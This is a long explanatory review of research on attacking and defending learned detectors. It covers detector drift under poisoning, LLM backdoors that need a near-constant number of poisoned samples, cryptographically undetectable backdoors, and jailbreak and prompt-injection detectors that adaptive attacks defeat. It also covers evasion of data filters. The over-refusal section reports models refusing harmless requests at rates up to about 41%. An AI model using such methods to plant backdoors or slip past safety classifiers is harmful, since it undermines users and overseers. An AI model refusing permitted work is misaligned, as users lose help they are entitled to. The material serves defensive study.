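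The attacker's best move is to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point further in would move the centre less. Suppose the detector keeps a window of n points, and each new point replaces an average one. A boundary point is a distance r closer to the target than the average point it replaces, so the centre moves by r/n. The accepted region moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point further out and move the centre by another r/n. After i points, the centre has moved by r × i/n.

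Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the data varied. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of points sent, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

A detector that never discards data is much harder to move, because each new point has less weight than the one before. The first boundary point moves the centre by about r/n, but once the stored data have doubled, a boundary point moves it by only r/2n. Adding up these shrinking steps gives a total of about r × ln(1 + i/n). To move the centre by D times r, the attacker therefore needs at least

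i = n(e^D − 1)

points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two cases compare as follows:

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed, window of 1,000 | Points needed, no forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3r | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
| 10r | 10,000 | about 22 million |

A detector that never discards old data also adapts ever more slowly to honest change. If a firm's customers gradually switch from desktop computers to phones, a detector that retains ten years of desktop traffic will keep flagging phones.

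### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

The table assumes that all the new data comes from the attacker. Suppose instead that attackers supply a share v of it and that the honest remainder has its average at the original centre. Let d be the distance the centre has moved so far. Each malicious point moves the centre forward by r/n. Each honest point pulls it back by d/n on average, because honest points lie on average a distance d behind the centre. The expected change per new point is

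v × r/n − (1 − v) × d/n

This is zero when d = r × v/(1 − v). Beyond that distance, the honest data move the centre back faster than the attackers move it forward.

Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same limit. It also gives the expected distance after i points, which is the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i. With v = 5% and n = 1,000, the expected distance never exceeds 0.053r, however many points arrive. It reaches 95% of that limit after about 3,200 points, about 160 of them from the attackers.

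Microsoft's condition that the quantity of malicious data be "sufficiently high" is thus incomplete. It holds for a detector with a fixed window and no limit on who contributes, where 3,000 points move the centre by 3r, but quantity alone is not enough if something caps the attackers' share.

The limit depends on the assumption, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial", that the detector accepts every honest point, even one that lies outside the accepted region after the centre has moved. Under this assumption, attackers must supply 75% of the data to move the centre by 3r. But all the honest points in the model lie within r of the original centre, so once the centre has moved by more than 2r, a real detector would reject them all, and no honest data would pull the centre back. Rejections begin well before that, and each one raises the attackers' share of the accepted data, so the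 attack speeds up as the centre moves.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. The operators monitor the false positive rate, and if it exceeds a set value α they restore an earlier version of the detector and stop it learning. The expected distance then stays below

r × (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, that is 0.058r, hardly more than before. The safeguard requires data that the operators know is honest, because they couldn't measure the false positive rate without it.

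Real attacks may need no more than these small distances. Kloft and Laskov took 2,950 harmless requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack, which they had edited to resemble harmless requests in everything but the malicious content. The attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted region. By the formula, attackers would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. One attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2% failed in simulation at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Kloft and Laskov point out that supplying 15% of the traffic to a busy website is expensive, but at a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, an attacker would need only about 180 malicious ones.

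### A small share of the data in the right place

Capping the overall share of planted data protects this detector because it has a single centre, and honest data of every kind help keep that centre in place. A more flexible model's output for each kind of input depends largely on training examples of that kind. Even if the 45 planted messages are only 0.0045% of a million training examples, they are still 90% of the Finnish messages with spreadsheets.

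An attacker can even create a region that contains no honest data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If no honest example contains the phrase, no honest data contradicts the poisoned examples. This would fit the results of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed almost the same, so the share needed fell about fortyfold. A percentage cap on poisoned data therefore gives less protection as training sets grow.

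The poisoned share still matters in some models, because a rarer trigger has to be stronger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small example exactly. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. An attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and relabels them as the other class. A linear classifier responds only to the change in the averages, which tilts its boundary by an amount proportional to πα. A new input with the trigger is also shifted by α in that direction, so the effect on its score is proportional to πα². An attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size must therefore make the trigger ten times stronger to keep the same effect.

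Seddik and Seddik then gave the classifier one curved feature that can line up with the trigger, as a neural network's features can during training. The effect becomes proportional to πα⁴, and the trigger has to be only 3.2 times stronger. In both versions, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², so a poisoned share of 1% has an effect on the order of 0.01%. A backdoor may therefore cause hardly any degradation to investigate, unlike the poisoning Microsoft warned about, which can go unnoticed "while model performance inexplicably degrades".

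The formulas come from a single artificial neuron whose feature Seddik and Seddik assumed to be aligned with the trigger, but neural networks they trained on standard image collections also needed weaker triggers when the networks' features could adapt. More poison doesn't always help the attacker. In the mathematical model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), raising the poisoned share of the training data makes a classifier more responsive to a weak trigger but can make it less responsive to a strong one.

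### Certified limits on the damage

Calculations about particular attacks cannot rule out a more harmful one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a limit on the harm that any attack could do against a given defence. The defender has n honest examples, and an attacker who knows all of them adds εn more. The defender deletes every example outside a permitted set, for instance those too far from the average of their class, and trains a classifier on the rest. Training minimises the loss, a number that is never negative and grows as the classifier's answers get worse.

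The limit follows from a comparison with any fixed model. Suppose a fixed model has an average loss of 0.05 on the honest data and a loss of 2 on the worst example in the permitted set. If the attacker adds 3%, the fixed model's loss on honest and poisoned examples together is at most

0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11

per honest example. The trained model can't have a higher total, because training would then have chosen the fixed model instead. Since the poisoned examples can't contribute a negative loss, the trained model's loss on the honest data alone is at most 0.11 too.

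Every fixed model gives a limit of this kind, and Steinhardt and colleagues search for the lowest. Their algorithm finds the permitted example on which the current model does worst, adjusts the model to it, and repeats. The examples it finds form an actual attack. The gap between the damage from this attack and the limit shows how much more damage a better attack could do.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first assumes a filter that knows the true average of each class. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of the attacks tried raised the error rate above 4%, even with poisoned data equal to 30% of the honest data. The certified upper limits on the error rate were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. On a third task, classifying IMDB reviews as favourable or unfavourable, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to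 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker had many ways to compose a harmful example that passed the filter.

A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that already include the poison. When the filter did this, the 30% attack on the 1s and 7s raised the error rate to 40%. The planted examples shifted the averages, which moved the boundary of the permitted set until the filter admitted points far outside the original set. This is much the same drift that Kloft and Laskov analysed, but it happens in a single round of training. When the attacker added 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the damage was small. Later researchers attacked such filters more aggressively in experiments.

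The certificates are approximate, and they hold only if the training set is large enough for the training loss to match the loss on new data. The loss must also be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) so that training reliably finds its lowest point, which excludes neural networks. Computing a certificate requires clean data, so a defender can use one to compare defences in advance but not to guarantee the performance of a model trained on data of unknown quality. Because a certificate limits only the average damage, a classifier can satisfy it and still misclassify every message of a rare kind.

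The certificates also assume that the filter removes little important honest data, which is doubtful when rare examples matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed a model in which extreme values are fairly common and carry useful information. The defender scales down any example whose influence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold limits the poison's influence but also discards more information from honest data.

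In a smooth model without such extremes, the damage is usually proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000. Halder and colleagues' formulas give smaller reductions, even with the best threshold. If the chance of a value above t falls as 1/t², the same clean-up cuts the damage by a factor of 100 when training data are plentiful, but by a factor of only 10 when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of quantities the model has to learn. So removing most of the poison may leave more of the damage than the smooth model predicts.

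### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A defender could also inspect the finished model instead of the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can fail completely if the attacker trains the model. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company change a few insignificant digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

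Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the secret key, the bank can't feasibly find an application on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

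The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It shows that a bank cannot detect the backdoor if it can only submit applications and see the answers. A bank that examined the classifier's internal structure might notice the signature check. Further training on the bank's own data may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build the network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

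The second backdoor stays hidden even from a bank that can read every number in the model. It works for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through cosine functions with random weights and trains only the final layer. The company follows the method exactly, on data that the bank has chosen, but takes the random weights from a doctored source. These weights look like ordinary bell-curve noise but are regularly spaced along one secret direction. Moving an application slightly in that direction flips the sign of every cosine and reverses the decision. Telling the doctored weights from real noise is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve these problems. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anyone who sees one application before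 and after the change can subtract one version from the other to find the secret direction.

Neither proof applies to an attacker who only contributes to a public dataset, because the attacker rebuilds the model in the first construction and controls the random numbers in the second. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning alone would stay undetectable, because statistical tests for poisoned data exist. The second construction also covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Most neural networks adjust all their weights in training, which might destroy the hidden pattern.

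Some countermeasures do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them, which would take much extra computation. It could also classify many copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier useless for honest applicants.

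*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who control only the labels on their training examples cannot use cryptography to hide the trigger rule, which determines which inputs set off the backdoor. The attacker plants the rule by labelling examples according to it, so if the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

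Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

The proof is less useful to a defender who doesn't yet know of an attack. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor, and it excludes attackers who also tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret. The defender must have inputs that contain the trigger and know which ones they are. In practice, these come from deliberate probing or from investigating an earlier incident. A company that has recovered three of the several hundred triggered prompts an attacker planted has no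 guarantee of working out the rest.

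## Experiments with detectors of malicious inputs

Microsoft's first claim concerned what models could do in practice, which theorems alone can't settle. By the end of 2018, researchers had tested many detectors, mostly on collections of small images. Most newer tests use prompts for large language models.

### Confidence and likelihood

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence, flagging any input whose most probable label scores below, say, 80%. This works only if confidence falls when an input is unfamiliar, and often it doesn't. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which simply rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict the wrong digit with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that an adversary can also easily control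 a network's confidence. A confidence threshold is therefore most useful against attackers who don't know about it.

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate how probable each input is, and to flag the improbable ones. This again uses the −log p(x) score, which researchers had proposed by 1994. By 2018 they had neural networks, called generative models, that could estimate probabilities for whole images. Nalisnick and colleagues found, contrary to what they expected, that these models assigned higher probabilities to foreign images than to images like their training data.

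They measured probability in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store each number in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image.

| Model trained on | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

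A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average house number needed about 3,300 fewer bits than the average photograph of the kind the model had trained on. A detector that flags improbable images would therefore flag the dogs and trucks before the house numbers. The scores of the whole house-number collection had shifted, so a few extreme images couldn't explain the result. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more probable than house numbers.

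Generative models tend to make this mistake when the foreign images are "simpler" than the training images, according to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation that a biased coin can illustrate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never come up because almost all sequences contain about 600 heads. Likewise, an input can have a higher probability than typical inputs do. Their test therefore flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low probability, and it detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases.

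The house numbers were unusual inputs, but nobody had designed them to deceive a detector. The likelihood detectors still failed to recognise them, even though recognising unusual inputs should be easier than recognising malicious ones. The typicality test fixes only part of that failure.

### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Adversarial examples might still be detectable from marks that the alteration leaves. In about a year, seven papers proposed ten detectors that relied on such marks. Three used a second neural network to recognise altered images, and three used principal component analysis, which describes images by the main ways in which they vary. Two applied other statistical tests. The remaining two checked whether blurring the image or making random changes to the network changed the classifier's answer.

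Carlini and Wagner tested all ten detectors, mostly on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector.

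Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a stronger general attack than the original papers had. One detector, a network that read the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks on photographs. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal inputs.

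Examining many images together didn't help. Carlini and Wagner used one of the statistical tests to compare a batch of altered photographs with a batch of natural ones, and it found no significant difference, even with 10,000 images. Tulsiani's result that error rates shrink as the number of samples grows applies to the best possible test, which this one only approximated.

The attacker with perfect knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, and three made it only slightly harder. The other two had a noticeable effect only on simple datasets. Against two of the added networks, the attack on digits succeeded every time and needed changes only about 10% larger than without them. An attacker with limited knowledge still succeeded against those two networks 98% of the time.

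The most resistant detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, since the detector still caught 60% of the altered images, but their next attempt succeeded 98% of the time. Researchers who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly good defence. On photographs, the successful attack needed changes about five times larger than usual, though people still couldn't see them.

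Some supposed marks of adversarial examples were peculiar to the test data. In the digit collection, each digit is centered in its frame, and the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks changed those pixels slightly, and one detector was picking up this difference. It found nothing on photographs, which have no empty border. Another detector was based on the assumption that altered images would have a lower estimated probability than the originals, as calculated from the classifier's last hidden layer. For 80% of the photographs, the altered version had a higher estimated probability.

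Carlini and Wagner concluded that there are "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". Tramèr later proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier, which helps explain why such properties were so hard to find. The experiments support Microsoft's first claim for small images and well-informed attackers. They provide less evidence about attackers who can't study a detector in advance.

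### Detectors for language-model prompts

Attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to obtain an answer that the model's safety training should prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or web page. Detectors for both measure how improbable the text is, examine the values the model computes while processing it, or compare it with known attacks.

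The usual measure of improbable text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a language model gives each token of a message a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For a string of random characters, it could be in the thousands. Automated attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector produce text with high perplexity, which makes them easy to catch, according to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). But perplexity might also be high for a harmless list of part numbers, and it is low for a dangerous question written in good English.

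Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An anomaly detector can compare a new prompt's activations with those from past prompts. Recent work more often uses a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the content is harmful. It needs very little computing power because the model has already produced the activations. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on a large model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

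Cunningham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. About 1.4% of the attacks still succeeded. The probe and a separate classifier made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

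*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports similar savings in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini models instructed to judge the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the other 8% of prompts to a language model. It made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

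Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The Gemini experiments give this argument little support, because Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Other detectors are separate language models, often small ones, that developers train on harmless prompts and known attacks. Published detectors of prompt attacks have mostly failed against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested four detectors, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them.

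*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures as it tried to make language models reveal secrets embedded by the testers. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code can work when the defender knows exactly what must not get out, because it doesn't have to judge anybody's intent, but few kinds of harm can be specified so precisely.

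*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also recommends looking beyond the wording of the prompt. It suggests that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as a text's provenance or disagreement between several models.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A model that refuses dangerous requests acts as a detector, and refusing a harmless request is a false positive. Over-refusal benchmarks measure these false positives with prompts that are safe to answer but contain something alarming. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

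*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 language models and found that their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Many of the refused prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or sensitive social topics. One model, Llama-3-8B, refused to create a website on the grounds that its content would be "debatable". The audit attributes such refusals to models reacting to surface signs of risk instead of reasoning about the user's intent.

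The same audit measured how often each model complied with harmful requests and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between harmful compliance and over-refusal. If all the models could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts equally well and differed only in strictness, the correlation would be strongly negative, because stricter models would refuse more of both. The result suggests that some models distinguish the two kinds of prompt much better than others, so a high false positive rate isn't simply a side effect of safety. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because several models complied with almost no harmful requests, leaving little variation for over-refusal to explain.

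A model can have a low refusal rate simply because it answers everything. To detect this, *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, added 15 control prompts that a good model should refuse. Each model received each control prompt five times, with a target of at least 95% refusals, which allows at most three answers in 75 attempts. Meeting the target shows only that a model recognises those 15 requests.

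The control prompts have no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, while the most sensitive prompts in the main set come with a legitimate research context. In such cases the stated purpose helps decide whether a request is acceptable. However, a malicious user can lie about the purpose, and a researcher may not think to mention it.

These over-refusal benchmarks test something slightly different from Microsoft's first claim. A question about killing a Python process looks harmful if one reads only the verb, but programmers ask it often, so it is benign but not an anomaly. A model could score perfectly on these benchmarks and still mistake a rare dialect or an odd file format for an attack.

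### Classifiers trained on a written definition of harm

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for harmful content rather than unusual content. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone obtain restricted ones. A language model then generates thousands of example prompts and answers of both kinds. The developers translate the examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results.

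The developers rewrite the harmless examples as well as the harmful ones, so a classifier can't separate them merely by noticing a foreign language or a strange style. This directly teaches it to ignore unusualness, at least of the kinds the developers thought to include.

In the original system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer as it appeared, stopping the answer if its score passed a threshold. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Some 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so nobody could have used it commercially.

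Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and less than 5% succeeded with them. The refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase wasn't statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

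People did better than the automated test at getting past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge with eight forbidden questions, in which 339 participants got past at least one. Four got past all eight, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and the classifiers didn't change during the challenge, whereas a company can change its classifiers after an attack.

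The successor system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper replaces the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless only when read without the prompt that produced them. To reduce computation, a probe examines every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. As with Microsoft's pipeline for network records, a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check.

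Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" each time an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
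| One classifier reading prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it had only one, which is too few for a confident comparison. At the older system's rate, its 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Both calculations assume that the queries were independent and the attackers equally skilled, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between tests.

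Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct relative to the 0.38% in the earlier paper. However, when Cunningham and colleagues remeasured an older-style system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in compute is much clearer, and Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model it protects.

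A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If 100 of the million were malicious, as in the earlier example, and the system caught them all, four in five refusals would still affect harmless users. Even so, 20% of refusals would be correct, far more than the 1.5% of alerts that were real in that example. The 0.05% rate comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, so it reflects what people normally ask.

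A detector that withstands paid attackers may still fail against others. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed much effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a later automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of trials on three Claude models.

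Average refusal rates can also hide a heavy burden on particular users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with stricter filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to a weaker model, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. An immunologist complained that standard cancer terminology triggered the switch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered it, although the model soon answered the same question normally. These are anecdotes, but they fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that false alarms were more noticeable in chemistry, where legitimate questions most resemble the forbidden ones.

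### Tests with ordinary, unusual and malicious inputs

A direct test of Microsoft's first claim would include ordinary inputs, benign anomalies and attacks, and report separate false positive rates for the first two. Such experiments are rare. The tests of generative models had no attacker, and Carlini and Wagner compared altered images only with ordinary ones, leaving out harmless oddities such as images taken through a fogged lens. Goldwasser and colleagues tried both a simulated spammer and harmless capital letters, but in separate tests.

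Kramár and colleagues came closest to testing whether detectors can tell malicious inputs from merely unusual ones. They chose cyberattacks partly because attackers' requests closely resemble those of people who defend computer systems. Their harmless test data included traffic unrelated to security, "hard negatives" that resembled attacks, and long prompts from random traffic. They also tested the probes on short, long and multi-turn attacks.

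The long prompts are the best test of the first claim because the training data contained none, either harmless or malicious. Harmless long prompts were therefore benign anomalies for the probes, and long attacks were equally unfamiliar, so a probe couldn't separate the two by length. An existing type of probe, which takes a weighted average of all the tokens' scores, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Averaging can also hide a short harmful passage in a long document. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the highest score from each of several parts of the probe, and accuracy on long prompts improved.

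The probe's design therefore caused part of the confusion between unusual and malicious prompts, and the researchers could reduce it without collecting long training examples, which would have raised training costs more than tenfold. Even with the new design, Kramár and colleagues found that probes needed varied training data, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult. Their main error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on prompts unrelated to security, so a probe can score well while flagging many of the requests security staff make.

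## Experiments with detectors of poisoned training data

Defenders can compare training examples with one another before training the final model, but this helps only if poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. Most methods assume that poisoned examples look odd or make the model less accurate, or that the model processes them differently.

### Removing outliers

Outlier removal applies an anomaly detector to the training set. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González et al., 2018) tests a version in which the defender starts with some trusted examples, known to be clean, and sorts them by label, such as spam or good email. Each new example gets a score, such as its distance from the fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label. The defender picks a threshold that, say, 99% of the trusted examples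 fall below, and deletes every new example that scores above it. Sorting by label matters because a poisoned example may be unusual only for its label, like a lottery offer labeled as good email.

The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and chose examples to do as much damage as possible without taking any filter into account. On Spambase, a collection of emails, adding 40 poisoned examples to 200 honest ones raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. The best filters brought it back to about 11% and the worst to about 14%. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, adding poisoned examples in the same proportion raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%. The best filters reduced it to 7%, still almost twice the original rate.

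The filters worked because the attack was designed to do the most damage per example. The classifiers were linear, and the further an example lies from the rest of the data, the more it can shift a linear classifier. The poisoned examples therefore ended up far from the clean data.

A cruder attack did less damage without a filter but was harder to catch, so it did more damage once a filter was in place. The attacker took real emails at random and gave them the wrong label, which raised the error rate on Spambase to 18.0%. The filter reduced that only to 14.9%, whereas it had cut the error from the more sophisticated attack to 11.6%.

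These results also depended on having a lot of trusted data. Paudice and colleagues propose the method for organisations that can check only a small fraction of their data, but in the experiments the trusted set was as large as the training set. A defender with that much trusted data could have trained on it alone. The method makes more sense for a firm that checks a few thousand emails once and then filters new ones for years, although honest mail would gradually become less like the trusted sample and the filter would delete more of it.

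### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied an attacker who plans for the filter in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They tested five filters, none of which had any trusted data. Each learned what was normal from the honest and poisoned examples together and then deleted the 5% of each class that scored as most anomalous. The scores measured

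- distance from the average of the example's class,
- distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages,
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour,
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example, and
- how much of the example the main patterns in the data leave unexplained.

The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the honest data, or about 120 messages for the Enron email collection and 750 reviews for the IMDB film review collection. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews. Each filter deleted more examples than the attacker had added, so the filters failed because they deleted the wrong ones.

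| Data | Attack designed to pass the filters | Poison added | Error before attack | Error after attack and filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spambase emails (Paudice and colleagues) | No | 20% | 11.2% | 11.1–13.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s (Paudice and colleagues) | No | 20% | 3.7% | 7.0–15.5% |
| Enron emails (Koh and colleagues) | Yes | 3% | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews (Koh and colleagues) | Yes | 3% | 12% | 29% |

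The attack works partly because poisoned examples can make one another look normal. A single strange email has no close neighbours, but each email in a group of similar strange ones has several. A model also tends to fit a group better than a single outlier, so the group no longer stands out as badly fitted. Grouping helps less against a filter based on class averages, because 3% of the data hardly moves an average. But that also lets the attacker predict the filter's limit and choose the most harmful examples inside it.

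The attacks did less damage when they were less carefully planned or when the attacker knew less about the defender. When one of the attacks spread its poison out instead of grouping it, two of the filters kept the error rate on Enron to 11% or less. In the main tests, the attackers had the honest training data and the test data, and knew the training procedure. Without the test data, the most robust attack raised the error rate to 19% instead of 24%. The attacks were also less effective on two image tasks for which Steinhardt and colleagues had earlier certified low limits on the damage.

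Trusted data would have helped against some of these attacks, because a group of strange emails is far from every trusted email even when its members are close to one another. But Koh and colleagues worked out the limits of the two average-based filters from honest data alone, so their poison would probably have passed those filters even if the defender had set them with trusted examples. All the classifiers in both papers were small and linear, so the exact error rates are a poor guide to modern systems, and the difference between attacks that ignore the filter and attacks that allow for it is the more lasting result.

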